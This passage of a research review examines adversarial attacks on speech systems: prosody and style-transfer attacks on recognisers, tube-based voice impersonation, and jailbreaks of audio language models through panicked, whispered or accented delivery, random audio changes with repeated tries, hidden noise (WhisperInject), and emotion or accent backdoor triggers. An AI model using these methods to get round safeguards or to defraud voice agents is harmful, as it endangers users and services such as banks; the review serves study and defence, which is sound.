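| Pitch only | 68% success | 8% success |
| Rhythm only | 71% | 76% |
| Pitch and rhythm | 85% | 82% |

Attacks that used noise without style transfer succeeded 61% of the time. In the search without noise, rhythm accounted for nearly all of the effect, and Jin and colleagues do not explain why pitch mattered so little. An attacker can change the rhythm only to a limited extent, because people could not understand speech with a random rhythm.

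Eighty listeners rated the version without noise 3.68 for quality on average, compared with 2.10 for the version with noise and 4.35 for the unaltered recordings. Style transfer without any attack scored 3.50, so the style model seems to cause the loss of quality, and a better one might avoid much of it. However, the success rates come from favourable conditions, since the attack is white-box and DeepSpeech 2 already got about 22% of words wrong in unaltered speech.

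The same approach works with other attributes and other kinds of sound. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists an attack on speech recognisers that only changes the playback speed. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes searching a music generator's inputs for ones that produce music a translation system will interpret as a chosen sentence. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) examines how an audio language model's refusals may change when the same harmful request is spoken in different ways.

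### Tests on newer recognisers

The recognisers in the SMACK and style-transfer experiments all predate 2024, and the commercial services have changed since. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), which is mainly about a new detector, includes an independent repeat of SMACK. On 500 recordings, the attack succeeded 87.6% of the time against a newly trained copy of DeepSpeech 2, close to the original 88.3%. This is good evidence that the method works as described, but DeepSpeech 2 dates from 2016.

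*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to newer recognisers. It presents AudioShield, a system meant to protect phone calls from mass transcription. A speech model compresses the caller's voice into a list of numbers, AudioShield adds a universal perturbation to that list, and the model turns the result back into speech. Jin and colleagues calculated the perturbation on DeepSpeech 2 and tested it on other recognisers, counting a success when at least half of the characters in the transcript were wrong. AudioShield succeeded on 85.4% of recordings with Whisper-large-v3, 77.2% with the audio language model Qwen-Audio, and between 77.8% and 90.6% with four commercial services.

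AudioShield sounds less natural than SMACK did in SMACK's own tests. Forty-nine listeners gave AudioShield an average score of 2.91 out of 5, still about twice the scores of the three universal noise attacks in the same test. The detector that failed on SMACK worked better on AudioShield. Its AUC was 0.88 when it compared the first three-quarters of a recording with the whole, but it was no better than guessing when it used only the first quarter.

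Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, go a step further and attack recognisers that already have defences against noise. An encoder E turns the recording x into features that describe the sounds of speech, the attack changes those features, and a vocoder V, a network that generates audio from features, rebuilds the recording:

x* = V(E(x) + δ), where the size of δ is at most 10% of the size of E(x)

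The attack still limits how much the features can change, but not how much the samples can. A small change to the features can greatly alter the rebuilt waveform. The program also penalises jitter and high-frequency artefacts, as a rough substitute for asking people how the speech sounds.

The attack raised the word error rate of Whisper-small from 4.75% to 75.4%. Liao and colleagues then tested it on four versions of the model that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The attack still caused error rates of 67% to 71%. The universal noise of Raina and colleagues, which caused a 99.5% error rate in the undefended model, caused only about 6% in the defended ones, roughly the same as clean speech. Training against added noise therefore protected the models well against noise but gave them little protection against changes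 to the features.

Both of these newer attacks are untargeted, so they could corrupt a voice agent's transcript but not insert an instruction the attacker chose. The evidence that prosody can force a particular transcript still comes from older recognisers.

### Speaking through a tube

All of these attacks use a computer to produce the audio, and many speaker verification systems try to detect this by looking for traces of a loudspeaker or synthetic speech. In *Tubes Among Us*, Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2022) avoided both kinds of trace by having a person talk through a plastic tube.

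A tube strengthens sound near its resonant frequency and the multiples of that frequency, and weakens the rest. For a tube of length L and diameter d, open at both ends, the resonant frequency is

f₀ = c ÷ (2 × (L + 0.8d))

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. A tube 61.3 cm long and 4 cm wide resonates at 343 ÷ (2 × (0.613 + 0.032)) ≈ 266 Hz, just above the usual pitch range of a woman's voice. This changes the apparent pitch of the speaker, which speaker recognition systems are sensitive to. The attacker records a few sentences, simulates different tubes on a computer, and uses the system's confidence scores to find one that makes the voice match the victim's. The attacker then gets a tube of that size and speaks through it. No recording of the victim is necessary.

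In the simulations, a typical attacker could pass as about 500 of the 7,205 people enrolled in one system. Fourteen volunteers then tried the predicted impersonations by speaking through real tubes, and 61.6% worked. When volunteers watched videos of some of the same targets and tried to imitate them without a tube, 6.2% of attempts worked.

The tubes also fooled systems designed to detect fake speech. Ahmed and colleagues tested five such detectors, set to accept all normal live speech. The best one still accepted 77% of the tube recordings. After retraining on speech through tubes, it accepted 19%.

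This would be a difficult way to rob Maria's bank. An attacker targeting one particular person has roughly a 7% chance (500 out of 7,205) that a suitable tube exists. The attacker also needs confidence scores to find it efficiently, but the bank's agent reveals only whether the caller passed. The systems in the experiment chose the most similar enrolled speaker and gave tube recordings lower confidence scores, so a bank with a strict threshold would probably reject some of them. The tests used a microphone in a quiet laboratory, not a phone line. The speech does not sound ordinary either, since listeners rated 63% of the tube samples unnatural. But the experiment undermines the assumption that a live human voice cannot be an impersonation.

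### Are these just ordinary mistakes?

Speech recognisers often make mistakes, so a program that tries a thousand renditions of a sentence and keeps the one that fails may have found only an ordinary mistake. On this view, SMACK is just an efficient way to collect errors that would have happened anyway, and it reveals no special weakness.

Ordinary variation in speech and recording conditions can cause recognisers to make mistakes. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested current recognisers in financial voice assistants on speakers with British accents. They got 6.0% of words wrong in clean audio, 12.9% over a simulated phone connection and 28.6% when several problems occurred together. In *PAREDA* (2026), speeding up recordings of research discussions by half reduced the accuracy of every model tested. For one group of speakers, the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper service rose from 18.2% to 26.0%.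 Earlier studies summarised in *Assessing the Feasibility of Lightweight Whisper Models for Low-Resource Urdu Transcription* (2025) link Whisper's errors to the prosody of speakers' native languages and found that shifting the pitch or stretching the timing reduces accuracy. SMACK also works best between phrases that sound alike, which a recogniser is most likely to confuse in normal use.

The objection is weaker for noise attacks. Raina et al. and Xie et al. found that random noise of similar strength had almost no effect, so their attacks caused errors that ordinary noise wouldn't have. Even so, noise attacks on DeepSpeech also exploit systematic confusions between speech sounds, according to *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025).

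However, SMACK usually produced the exact phrase its designers wanted, and a recogniser makes any one particular error far less often than it makes errors overall. But SMACK needed an average of 1,157 queries, so luck could still play a part. If each query were an independent random try, that average would mean that about one rendition in 1,157 produced the target, which seems possible for two phrases that sound alike. A direct test would give the same recogniser the same number of renditions with random prosody and count how often the target appeared. Yu and colleagues compared SMACK only with noise attacks, so their results can't show whether it does better than chance.

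A recogniser can be reliable for its customers and still be easy to attack. Suppose it transcribes a certain sentence as the attacker's phrase once in every 1,000 natural renditions. A customer who says the sentence once a month would encounter that error about once in 83 years. An attacker who tries 1,157 random renditions has a 69% chance of finding one that causes the error, and can then reuse the recording.

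The objection does change what a defender should do. If the recording is only an unusual rendition of an ordinary sentence, it may contain no trace of tampering for a detector to find. A recogniser that handles more kinds of speech correctly would give the attacker fewer errors to exploit, and would also help Maria when she calls with a heavy cold. Limiting the number of tries helps if the attacker has to test recordings on the bank's phone line, but it does little if the bank uses a commercial recogniser that anyone can rent, because the attacker can test recordings on that recogniser first and call the bank only once.

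## Does the manner of speaking change what an audio language model will do?

An audio language model can recognise every word of a request correctly and still respond differently depending on how the speaker sounds. It may comply with a request that it would otherwise refuse. Comparing the transcript with the speaker's words won't reveal this failure, because the two match. A recognition error, by contrast, appears in the transcript, and a more accurate recogniser would avoid it. A cascade isn't exposed to failures caused by the manner of speaking, because its language model receives only the transcript.

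Most of the research concerns jailbreaks, in which the speaker is the attacker. The attacker usually has no human listener to deceive, so the speech doesn't have to sound ordinary.

### One script, six deliveries

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, published in July 2026, Qian and Li changed only the delivery of spoken requests, not the words. They took 100 harmful requests from standard test sets and used a speech synthesiser to make 600 recordings, with each request read in six ways. The deliveries were panic and anger (to represent high arousal), a low commanding voice (authority), fast speech (to test speaking rate), a whisper and a neutral reading. Qian and Li set all recordings to the same loudness and dropped five requests, three of them because the transcripts didn't match the script closely enough.

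They counted a success only if at least two of three automatic judges called the answer harmful and it had some substance beyond a refusal. These are the results for the open model Qwen2-Audio, with one try per request:

| Delivery | Words per minute | Variation in pitch (neutral = 1) | Harmful answers to 95 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 150 | 1.0 | 4 (4%) |
| Panic | 185 | 2.4 | 38 (40%) |
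| Anger | 175 | 1.8 | 35 (37%) |
| Fast | 235 | 1.1 | 32 (34%) |
| Commanding | 140 | 0.9 | 29 (31%) |
| Whisper | 120 | 0.4 | 28 (29%) |

A slow whisper worked almost as well as fast speech, so high arousal can't be the whole explanation. The five successful deliveries have little in common except that none is neutral.

Five of the six deliveries use the same female voice. Qian and Li couldn't make that voice low enough to sound commanding, so they used a male voice for the commanding delivery, and its result may reflect the change of speaker. The overall finding changes little without it, since at least one of the six deliveries worked for 44 of the 95 requests, and at least one of the other five worked for 40.

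Qian and Li also tested whether emotional wording has the same effect as emotional delivery. Requests with urgent, angry or authoritative wording, read flatly, produced 11 harmful answers. Neutral wording with emotional delivery produced 44, and combining emotional wording and delivery produced 48, a difference that could be chance. The comparison between wording and delivery is probably uneven, because 44 is also the total for all six deliveries, which gave the model six chances to fail. But panic alone produced 38 harmful answers with a single try, so delivery had much more effect than wording.

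The number of tries matters more for the other models. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 95 requests (16%) in at least one of the six deliveries, compared with about 2% for a single neutral reading. If each try were independent, six neutral readings might have reached as much as 1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%, so extra tries could explain much of the gap. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash (21%) and SALMONN, another open model (40%), have the same weakness. Only the Qwen2-Audio results clearly separate the effect of delivery from the effect of repeated tries.

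The effect doesn't seem to depend on synthetic speech. Three people who were coached to sound panicked each recorded 20 of the requests, and 25 of the 60 recordings worked. But Qian and Li don't report a success rate for the same speakers using a neutral tone, so it is unclear how much the panic added.

### Why might delivery matter?

Earlier research on text models found that the numbers inside a model tend to shift in a particular direction when it is about to refuse. Qian and Li looked for such a direction in Qwen2-Audio and measured how far each delivery moved the model along it. Neutral speech scored +0.42, fast speech −0.18, commanding speech −0.24 and panic −0.31. Unusual delivery therefore seems to weaken the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal. The scores match the success rates only roughly, since commanding speech scored lower than fast speech but succeeded slightly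 less often.

Qian and Li also replaced the activity of one small component of the model with its activity during harmless requests. This made harmful answers less frequent, while random replacements made little difference. The researchers treat this result as a lead, not proof of a mechanism.

One possible reason for the shift is that safety training contains little emotional speech, so the model has not learned to refuse requests spoken that way. Another is that the model treats a distressed speaker as someone who needs immediate help. The second explanation doesn't account for why whispering works, but it fits the results by topic, since the attack worked on 10 of 15 requests about self-harm but only 4 of 14 involving hate speech.

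A transcript can't show that the delivery changed the model's decision, but it still contains the harmful request, so a filter that reads it can block many of these attacks. Qian and Li tried a defence that checks the words, the delivery and the model's response, and the success rate on Qwen2-Audio fell from 46% to 6%. Removing the check on the words weakened the defence most. A transcript filter would be less useful at Maria's bank, where a request to send £500 to a new payee is often legitimate and reads the same whether the caller is calm or frantic. If the agent skipped a security question because the caller sounded desperate, the words of the request would not show why. Qian and Li tested harmful answers, not the use of tools, so their rates can't be applied to that case.

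### A conflicting result on emotion

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, found that emotion had almost no effect on Qwen2-Audio. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common test set, and synthesised each in a neutral tone and in five emotions at three intensities. They remade any emotional recording unless at least three annotators agreed on its emotion and intensity. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the neutral requests, 1.2% of the angry ones and 1.5% of the fearful ones, whereas Qian and Li got 37% for anger and 40% for panic with the same model.

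The two studies used different synthesisers, judges and sets of requests, and neither tested the other's recordings, so their results can't show which difference matters. The conflict suggests that "angry speech" is too broad a description to predict how a model will behave.

The other nine models in the 2025 study had no common weakness. Anger raised MiniCPM-o-2.6's rate of harmful answers from 3.3% to 8.0%, and strong anger raised it to 16.9%. For the smaller version of SALMONN, anger lowered the rate from 34.2% to 22.3%. Feng, Liu and colleagues conclude that medium intensity is often the most dangerous, but this was true of only five of the ten models, and some of the differences were tiny. For example, Qwen2-Audio gave 18 harmful answers out of 520 with medium sadness and 13 with strong sadness.

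An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data could also create this kind of weakness deliberately. The 2026 survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* cites experiments by two other teams in which an emotion or accent acted as a hidden trigger, even when the attacker altered only a small share of the training examples.

### Accents and languages

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, tested two kinds of synthetic accented English on five open models that usually refused harmful requests. When the voices were trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Singaporean, the models gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time on average, close to the 2.0% for American English. The rate was 11.4% for voices built for another language but made to read English, ranging from 2.8% for a Chinese voice to 19.3% for a Japanese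 one.

The first group better indicates how the models treat people with accents, and it shows hardly any effect. A voice designed for Japanese may pronounce English in ways few speakers do, and some of its higher rate could come from the models misrecognizing its words.

Changing the language also changes the words, so Roh and colleagues compared speech with text in each language. In German, the average rate was 12.3% for speech and 3.9% for the same requests as text. In English and Portuguese, the two rates were almost equal. The models' safety training therefore seems to carry over from text to speech better in some languages than in others.

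Adding echo and reverberation produced the paper's most dramatic results. With simulated room reverberation, the rate of harmful answers to Kenyan-accented requests rose from 4% to 61% for MERaLiON, one of the five models. But Whisper's word error rate on those recordings was 101%, so MERaLiON may not have understood the requests. The results with a simple echo are better evidence that the models' decisions changed. In German, the echo raised the average rate of harmful answers from 12.3% to 28.5%, while Whisper's word error rate was still only about 14%.

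### Checking that the meaning survives

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak*, tried to rule out mishearing in advance. Their benchmark contains 1,495 written jailbreaks converted to speech, along with seven ways to alter the recordings, including changes of speed, pitch and volume, short cuts and background noise. Instead of limiting the size of a change, they required the meaning to survive:

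S(x, x′) ≥ τ

Here x is the original recording, x′ is the altered one, S is the similarity between their transcripts, and τ is the lowest similarity allowed.

To set τ, Song and colleagues first had three students rate the clarity of 150 recordings from 0 to 10 as alterations accumulated. After 13 rounds, most recordings scored below 4, meaning that parts of the speech could be incomprehensible. Song and colleagues then applied 13 rounds to the whole collection, transcribed the results with Whisper and set τ to the average similarity to the original transcripts, 0.638. In the attack itself, they stopped at 10 rounds and checked the final recordings by hand.

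This limits how far the meaning can change, which suits the question better than a limit on noise. The limit is loose, however, because it was set at the point where listeners began to have trouble making out the words. It also does not require the speech to sound natural.

Within these limits, a program searched for the alterations that made each model's answer least like a standard refusal. All five models tested then refused less often, with the share of answers without a refusal phrase rising from 24% to 31% for GPT-4o and from 61% to 74% for Gemini. Song and colleagues conclude that the alterations make the models less safe, but the share of answers that a judge considered to break the rules fell for all five models, from 35% to 25% for GPT-4o, and the answers became less relevant to the requests. The models may have understood less and given vague answers. The paper gives two baselines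 for refusals, so the refusal and rule-breaking figures may not cover exactly the same recordings. Even so, a lower refusal rate alone is weak evidence that a jailbreak worked.

### Random changes and repeated tries

The search can also be completely random. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues described an attack that randomly changes a harmful request and resubmits it until the model complies. For audio, they recorded people reading 159 requests, randomly varied the speed, pitch and volume, and added background speech, noise and music. With up to 7,200 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 59% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% for both Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o's voice service, and 87% for the open model DiVA.

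The success rate followed a fairly regular curve as the number of tries, N, increased:

−ln(success rate) = a × N⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b depend on the model. Suppose a is 3 and b is 0.3. The success rate is then 5% after one try, 22% after 10, 47% after 100, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the left-hand side of the formula.

The curve rises much more slowly than it would if all requests were equally difficult. If every try had a 5% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent tries would succeed more than 99% of the time. In practice, the easy requests succeed early and the difficult ones remain. Hughes and colleagues used the formula to predict the results of 7,200 audio tries from the first 1,000, with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

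Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent b changes slowly as tries accumulate. In Biroli's model, failures eventually disappear faster than a formula with a fixed b predicts. This fits Hughes and colleagues' observation that their forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break. Biroli tested only text models, so the correction still needs checking on speech.

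The audio attack succeeds largely by chance. When Hughes and colleagues replayed recordings that had worked once, they got a harmful answer only 15% of the time on average. Speeding up the original speech by 10% before applying the same changes made success about ten times less likely. None of the 480 combinations of changes they examined worked on more than 4% of requests. Still, over 500 tries, changing the recording was three times as successful as repeating it unaltered on GPT-4o, and almost five times as successful on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

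Hughes and colleagues also tested changes of tone, accent or background sound one at a time. No single change raised the success rate by more than about five percentage points, far less than panic did for Qwen2-Audio. This is another reason not to assume that the July 2026 result applies to every model.

Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. Hughes and colleagues accepted any relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete. When Qian and Li repeated the attack with about 7,000 variations and stricter scoring, it succeeded on 41% of requests to Qwen2-Audio and 13% of requests to a version of GPT-4o. An attack that needs thousands of tries is poorly suited to Maria's bank, which locks an account after three failed calls. It is more practical against a consumer app that lets users try as often as they like.

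### Current commercial voice models

No published test appears to have measured whether tone affects refusals by commercial voice models released in 2026. The commercial models in Qian and Li's recent study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are several generations old. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) covers newer systems, including GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, but examines whether they act on what a voice conveys, not whether they refuse harmful requests.

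The closest evidence concerns the speaker's gender. *RedVox* (2026), a study of safety and fairness across languages, compared how eight models responded to men and women. Six showed no significant difference. GPT Realtime 2 gave slightly worse outcomes to men, and Phi-4-multimodal gave slightly worse outcomes to women.

Some newer models do very well on standard spoken tests. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that an open NVIDIA voice model refused all 520 AdvBench requests when an ordinary speech synthesiser read them. That result doesn't show how the model would respond to a panicked or whispering speaker. Qwen2-Audio refused about 97% of requests in the same benchmark, according to figures cited by Roh and colleagues, but the same model gave harmful answers to 40% of Qian and Li's requests when the voice sounded panicked.

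## Do listeners hear the difference?

Papers on adversarial audio often call an attack "imperceptible" or "natural-sounding". Some support the claim with a score that a program computes from the recordings, while others ask people to listen. The computed scores often don't match listeners' judgments, and two listening tests of the same attack can produce different results.

### Scores computed by a program

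Five scores are common in this research:

| Score | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | Compares the strength of the original with the strength of the change | Takes no account of human hearing |
| Mel-cepstral distance | Compares the smoothed spectra of two recordings, frame by frame | Largely ignores pitch |
| PESQ | Compares two recordings using a model of human hearing | Designed for faults in phone networks, not deliberate attacks |
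| STOI | Compares a recording with clean speech to estimate how intelligible it is | A fairly high score doesn't guarantee that people can understand the speech |
| NISQA | Uses a neural network to rate one recording, with no original to compare | An attack can fool the network |

To calculate the mel-cepstral distance, a program summarises the smoothed spectrum of each frame as a short list of numbers, c for the original and c′ for the altered recording. The distance for one frame is

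distance = (10 ÷ ln 10) × √(2 × sum over i of (cᵢ − c′ᵢ)²)

If each list has 12 numbers and every number changes by 0.1, the distance is about 2.1 dB. No single distance marks where people start to notice a change. The smoothing also removes most traces of pitch, so a flat and a lively reading of the same sentence can score as similar if their timing matches.

These scores are easy to compute and repeatable, so they are useful for comparing versions of one attack. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, for example, uses four of them to compare added noise with changes that resemble room echo. But *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) cautions that nobody knows how closely such scores, including PESQ, match human hearing.

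For music, measures such as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) agree poorly with listeners' judgments of similarity. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate the similarity of 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. They then compared how each measure and the listeners ranked the pairs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The SNR reached 0.18, and the best existing measure reached 0.35. The SNR might do better on added noise alone, since some of the alterations changed the speed or pitch, for which it means little.

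*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* compares two older attacks, E2E-VGuard and AudioShield, on a set of English speech recordings. Their average SNRs were 12.9 dB and −2.4 dB, so AudioShield's changes were almost six times as large relative to the speech. Yet 20 listeners who heard samples from the set gave the two attacks nearly the same score for audio quality, 2.67 and 2.63 out of 5. The quality scores did not capture a large difference in how much the voice still sounded like the original speaker, which the listeners rated 3.98 for E2E-VGuard and 1.66 for AudioShield.

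An attacker's program can also learn to exploit scores from neural networks. Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, considered using NISQA and similar networks to guide an attack meant to make speech unintelligible, but the program learned to fool the scoring network instead. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes deliberate attacks on such a network. So when a search for natural-sounding speech uses an automatic quality rating, as SMACK's does, a good final rating is weak evidence that people will agree. SMACK's designers also collected ratings from human listeners.

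### Asking people to listen

The simplest listening test produces a mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. The score measures how good a recording sounds overall, not whether listeners can tell that it has been changed. Ratings also depend on the other recordings in the test, since a mediocre clip may seem good after a very noisy one.

An ABX test measures whether people can hear a difference between two recordings. The listener hears A and B, then X, which is a copy of one of them, and says which one it matches. Someone who hears no difference will be right about half the time. This is a demanding test of hidden noise, but it doesn't suit natural-sounding perturbations, because listeners can hear that a sentence is faster in one recording than in the other even if both sound normal.

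In a transcription test, people write down what they hear. This can show that listeners can still make out the words after the attack, but not whether they notice the added noise, because a person can transcribe every word of a recording full of static.

The choice of question matters even when the recordings come from the same attack. Qin and colleagues tested their masked noise on 80 people recruited online, who each answered one of three questions about a series of clips without being told the purpose of the study.

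| Question | Unaltered audio | Masked noise | Carlini and Wagner's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (answered yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two clips is the original? (answered correctly) | 50% expected from guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (answered no) | 15% | 24% | 76% |

On the first question, which listeners answered without the original, their answers for the masked noise did not differ significantly from those for unaltered audio. When they could compare it with the original, they picked it out well above chance. The results are relevant to different attacks. The first is closer to the situation of the fraud analyst at Maria's bank, who has no original.

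The first column is just as important, because people also report noise in clean recordings. If 23% of listeners hear noise in an attack, that is only four percentage points more than for clean recordings. Without that comparison, the 23% could be mistaken for a substantial detection rate.

Masking does not always make the noise inaudible. Qin and colleagues also made a version of their attack to work in simulated rooms, and listeners heard noise in 83% of those clips, compared with 6% of the clean ones. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners rated 82% of the original recordings as clean but only 36% of those with masked noise. They could still write down the original words, and they rarely heard any of the attacker's.

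Some papers treat these two kinds of hiding as one. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) asked 25 people about each of six attacks in three stages. Participants first said whether they heard anything abnormal. The researchers then told them the clip contained a voice and asked what words they could hear, and finally had them choose the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the attacks, only one or two people chose correctly, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the attacks "sound like mere noise and are almost unnoticeable to humans". The last stage supports the claim that they sound like noise, but it doesn't show that they are almost unnoticeable, because people can notice a noise without finding words in it.

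The way researchers combine listeners' answers can also make an attack seem better hidden than it is. *Perceptible or Not?* (2026), a study of methods for tracing fake speech to the system that made it, asked 20 people aged 20 to 25 to compare original and altered recordings. It counted a change as perceptible if most of them heard it, so a change that nine of the 20 heard would count as imperceptible. The participants agreed fairly well, so close votes were probably uncommon, but the share of listeners who heard each change would be more informative.

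### Hidden noise against noise-suppression models

Schwarzer and colleagues took unusual care to keep their noise inaudible. They attacked four open models that remove background noise from speech, as video-calling software does. The attack adds masked noise to a recording so that the model outputs gibberish instead of clean speech. It is white-box, and the attacker has to calculate new noise for each recording.

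Schwarzer and colleagues set stricter limits because listeners had been able to hear earlier masked attacks. They lowered the estimated hearing threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. They also accounted for masking over time, since a loud sound can hide a quieter one that comes up to about a tenth of a second after it or very slightly before it. The attack left the output of all four models less intelligible than the input, as measured by STOI. The effect on Full-SubNet+ was about half as large as on the others, apparently because numerical problems disrupted the attacker's calculations.

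The listening tests used an even lower threshold, 16 dB below the estimate, and left out Full-SubNet+. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers took part, most of whom use high-quality headphones in their daily work. Each transcribed 18 five-second clips. Six were recordings with the hidden noise, six were normal output from the models, and six were the models' output for the attacked recordings. The participants understood the first two kinds reasonably well, but got almost none of the words in the third.

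The same people then took an ABX test with 12 pairs of recordings, each an original and its attacked version. They were right 59% of the time on average. This would happen if they heard a real difference in 18% of trials and guessed in the rest.

Whether 59% is better than guessing depends on the statistical test. Fifteen people each judged 12 pairs, giving 180 answers. If the answers were independent, guessing would produce a result this high only about 1% of the time. But everyone heard the same 12 pairs, so one or two badly hidden noises could have raised the average. Schwarzer and colleagues used a method that allows for differences among listeners and among clips. It put the lower limit for the true average at 47.8%, so they could not rule out guessing. They acknowledge that a less cautious test might have found a significant difference.

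Schwarzer and colleagues describe the noise as "generally imperceptible", which is reasonable for a typical listener and clip. But accuracy varied widely between participants and clips, so some people may have heard some of the attacks quite reliably. A test this small can also miss a real difference. For attacks through simulated rooms, the researchers loosened the limit to 6 dB below the threshold and could hear slight crackling themselves.

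STOI was less reliable for attacks meant to make the models output a sentence chosen by the attacker. Some outputs scored above 0.5 for similarity to the target speech, but a listener could make out only a faint robotic trace of it.

### Weaker claims about hiding

Some researchers now make a weaker claim than "imperceptible". The untargeted attack in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, for example, is meant only to leave a recording usable. The attacker computes the noise using several public speech encoders, then uses it against other systems. On English recordings from many speakers, the noise raised word error rates from 1–6% to 30–104% on seven recognisers that the attacker had not used to compute it. Slightly stronger random noise left the rates at 11% or below.

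In the listening test, 20 people rated four attacked sentences from 0 to 5. The average was 3.01 for audio quality, 4.32 for preserving the words and 3.87 for preserving the speaker's voice. The paper calls the audio quality acceptable because earlier research treats scores above 3 as acceptable. But given the margin of error, the true average could be anywhere from 2.73 to 3.29, so it may be below 3. The higher score for the words better supports the claim that the recordings remain usable.

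*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes WhisperInject, an attack on audio language models, but its claims about the attack changed between versions of the paper. The researchers start with a harmless spoken question about the weather. They find a harmful answer that the target model can produce, then calculate noise that, when added to the question, makes the model give that answer. The harmful request never appears in the final audio. Across five open models, the attack succeeded on 71% to 81% of requests from the AdvBench test set and 46% to 75% of those from JailbreakBench, depending on which automatic judge scored the answers. The attack is white-box, and the AdvBench results come from only 23 requests.

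In 2025, the paper described the perturbations as imperceptible. The summary of the February 2026 version called them "subtle", though an appendix still suggested that people might not notice them. That version also includes the instructions for a test called "Audio Imperceptibility Assessment". Raters only had to say whether a clip sounded like a particular harmless sentence, so they could answer yes even if they heard obvious noise.

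The current text claims that people can still recognise the harmless words, though they may notice distortion. They probably would notice it, because the noise can reach 0.2 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. That is ten times the limit that Raina and colleagues used against Whisper. If the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, the 0.2 limit allows noise twice as strong as the speech.

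The evidence for the narrower claim is good. Each of five listeners correctly identified the words in all 66 attacked clips. Dingeto and colleagues note that the clips contained few different sentences and that hearing them repeatedly may have helped the listeners. Even so, someone who overheard such a clip would probably take it for a bad recording of a question about the weather.

### A testable definition of "natural-sounding"

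An attacker who uses natural-sounding speech needs it to pass as ordinary, not to match an original. A paper could support that claim by comparing altered recordings with genuine ones in three ways:

- People who write down the words make about as many mistakes with the altered recordings as with the genuine ones.
- Where the speaker's identity matters, people accept the altered voice as that speaker about as often as they accept another genuine recording of the same person.
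- People who don't expect an attack find the altered recordings suspicious no more often than the genuine ones.

Whether altered speech must still sound like the same speaker depends on the threat model. It matters if someone alters a recording of Maria and plays it to a person who knows her, but much less if a stranger calls a shop's voice agent, because nobody there knows how the stranger normally sounds.

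For suspicion, researchers need to choose a margin m in advance and show that

share of altered recordings that listeners find suspicious − share of genuine recordings they find suspicious ≤ m

The genuine recordings should come from the same setting as the attack. A studio recording would be a poor comparison for a phone call, because compression and background noise can make honest callers sound odd.

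A result of "no significant difference" is not enough to show that listeners hear none, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose listeners find 20% of genuine calls suspicious, and researchers want to show that the attack raises this by less than five percentage points. Even if the attack causes no extra suspicion, they would need about 800 independent judgements of each kind of recording to have an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. They would need more if the same people judged many clips.

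People who are looking for an attack hear more, so a listening test should not warn them beforehand. Qin and colleagues found that practice alone made participants about three percentage points better at telling attacked from clean audio in the second half of the session. A more realistic test would give people an ordinary task, such as summarising customer calls, and ask afterwards whether anything seemed strange. The researchers could then reveal more in stages, as the 2018 study did. But such a test is expensive because each person can be surprised only once.

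*Piggybacking on Perception* comes closer to these conditions than most studies. It tested attacks played while people were talking to a device, including outdoors and in crowded places, and measured separately whether participants noticed a sound and whether they understood it. The two results differed clearly for commands in dialect, for example.

The main objection to this definition is that it has no sharp boundary. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) added speech to the soundtracks of videos at different volumes and asked 16 people whether they noticed and understood it. The researchers also measured how often the speech misled Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that answers questions about videos.

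| Volume setting of the added speech | Listeners noticed it | Listeners understood every word | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 4% | 32% |
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 55% |

With the added speech muted, the success rate was 18%. These results show no natural point at which the speech becomes noticeable. Any cut-off is a choice, like the margin m, and would probably shift with different listeners, equipment or background noise.

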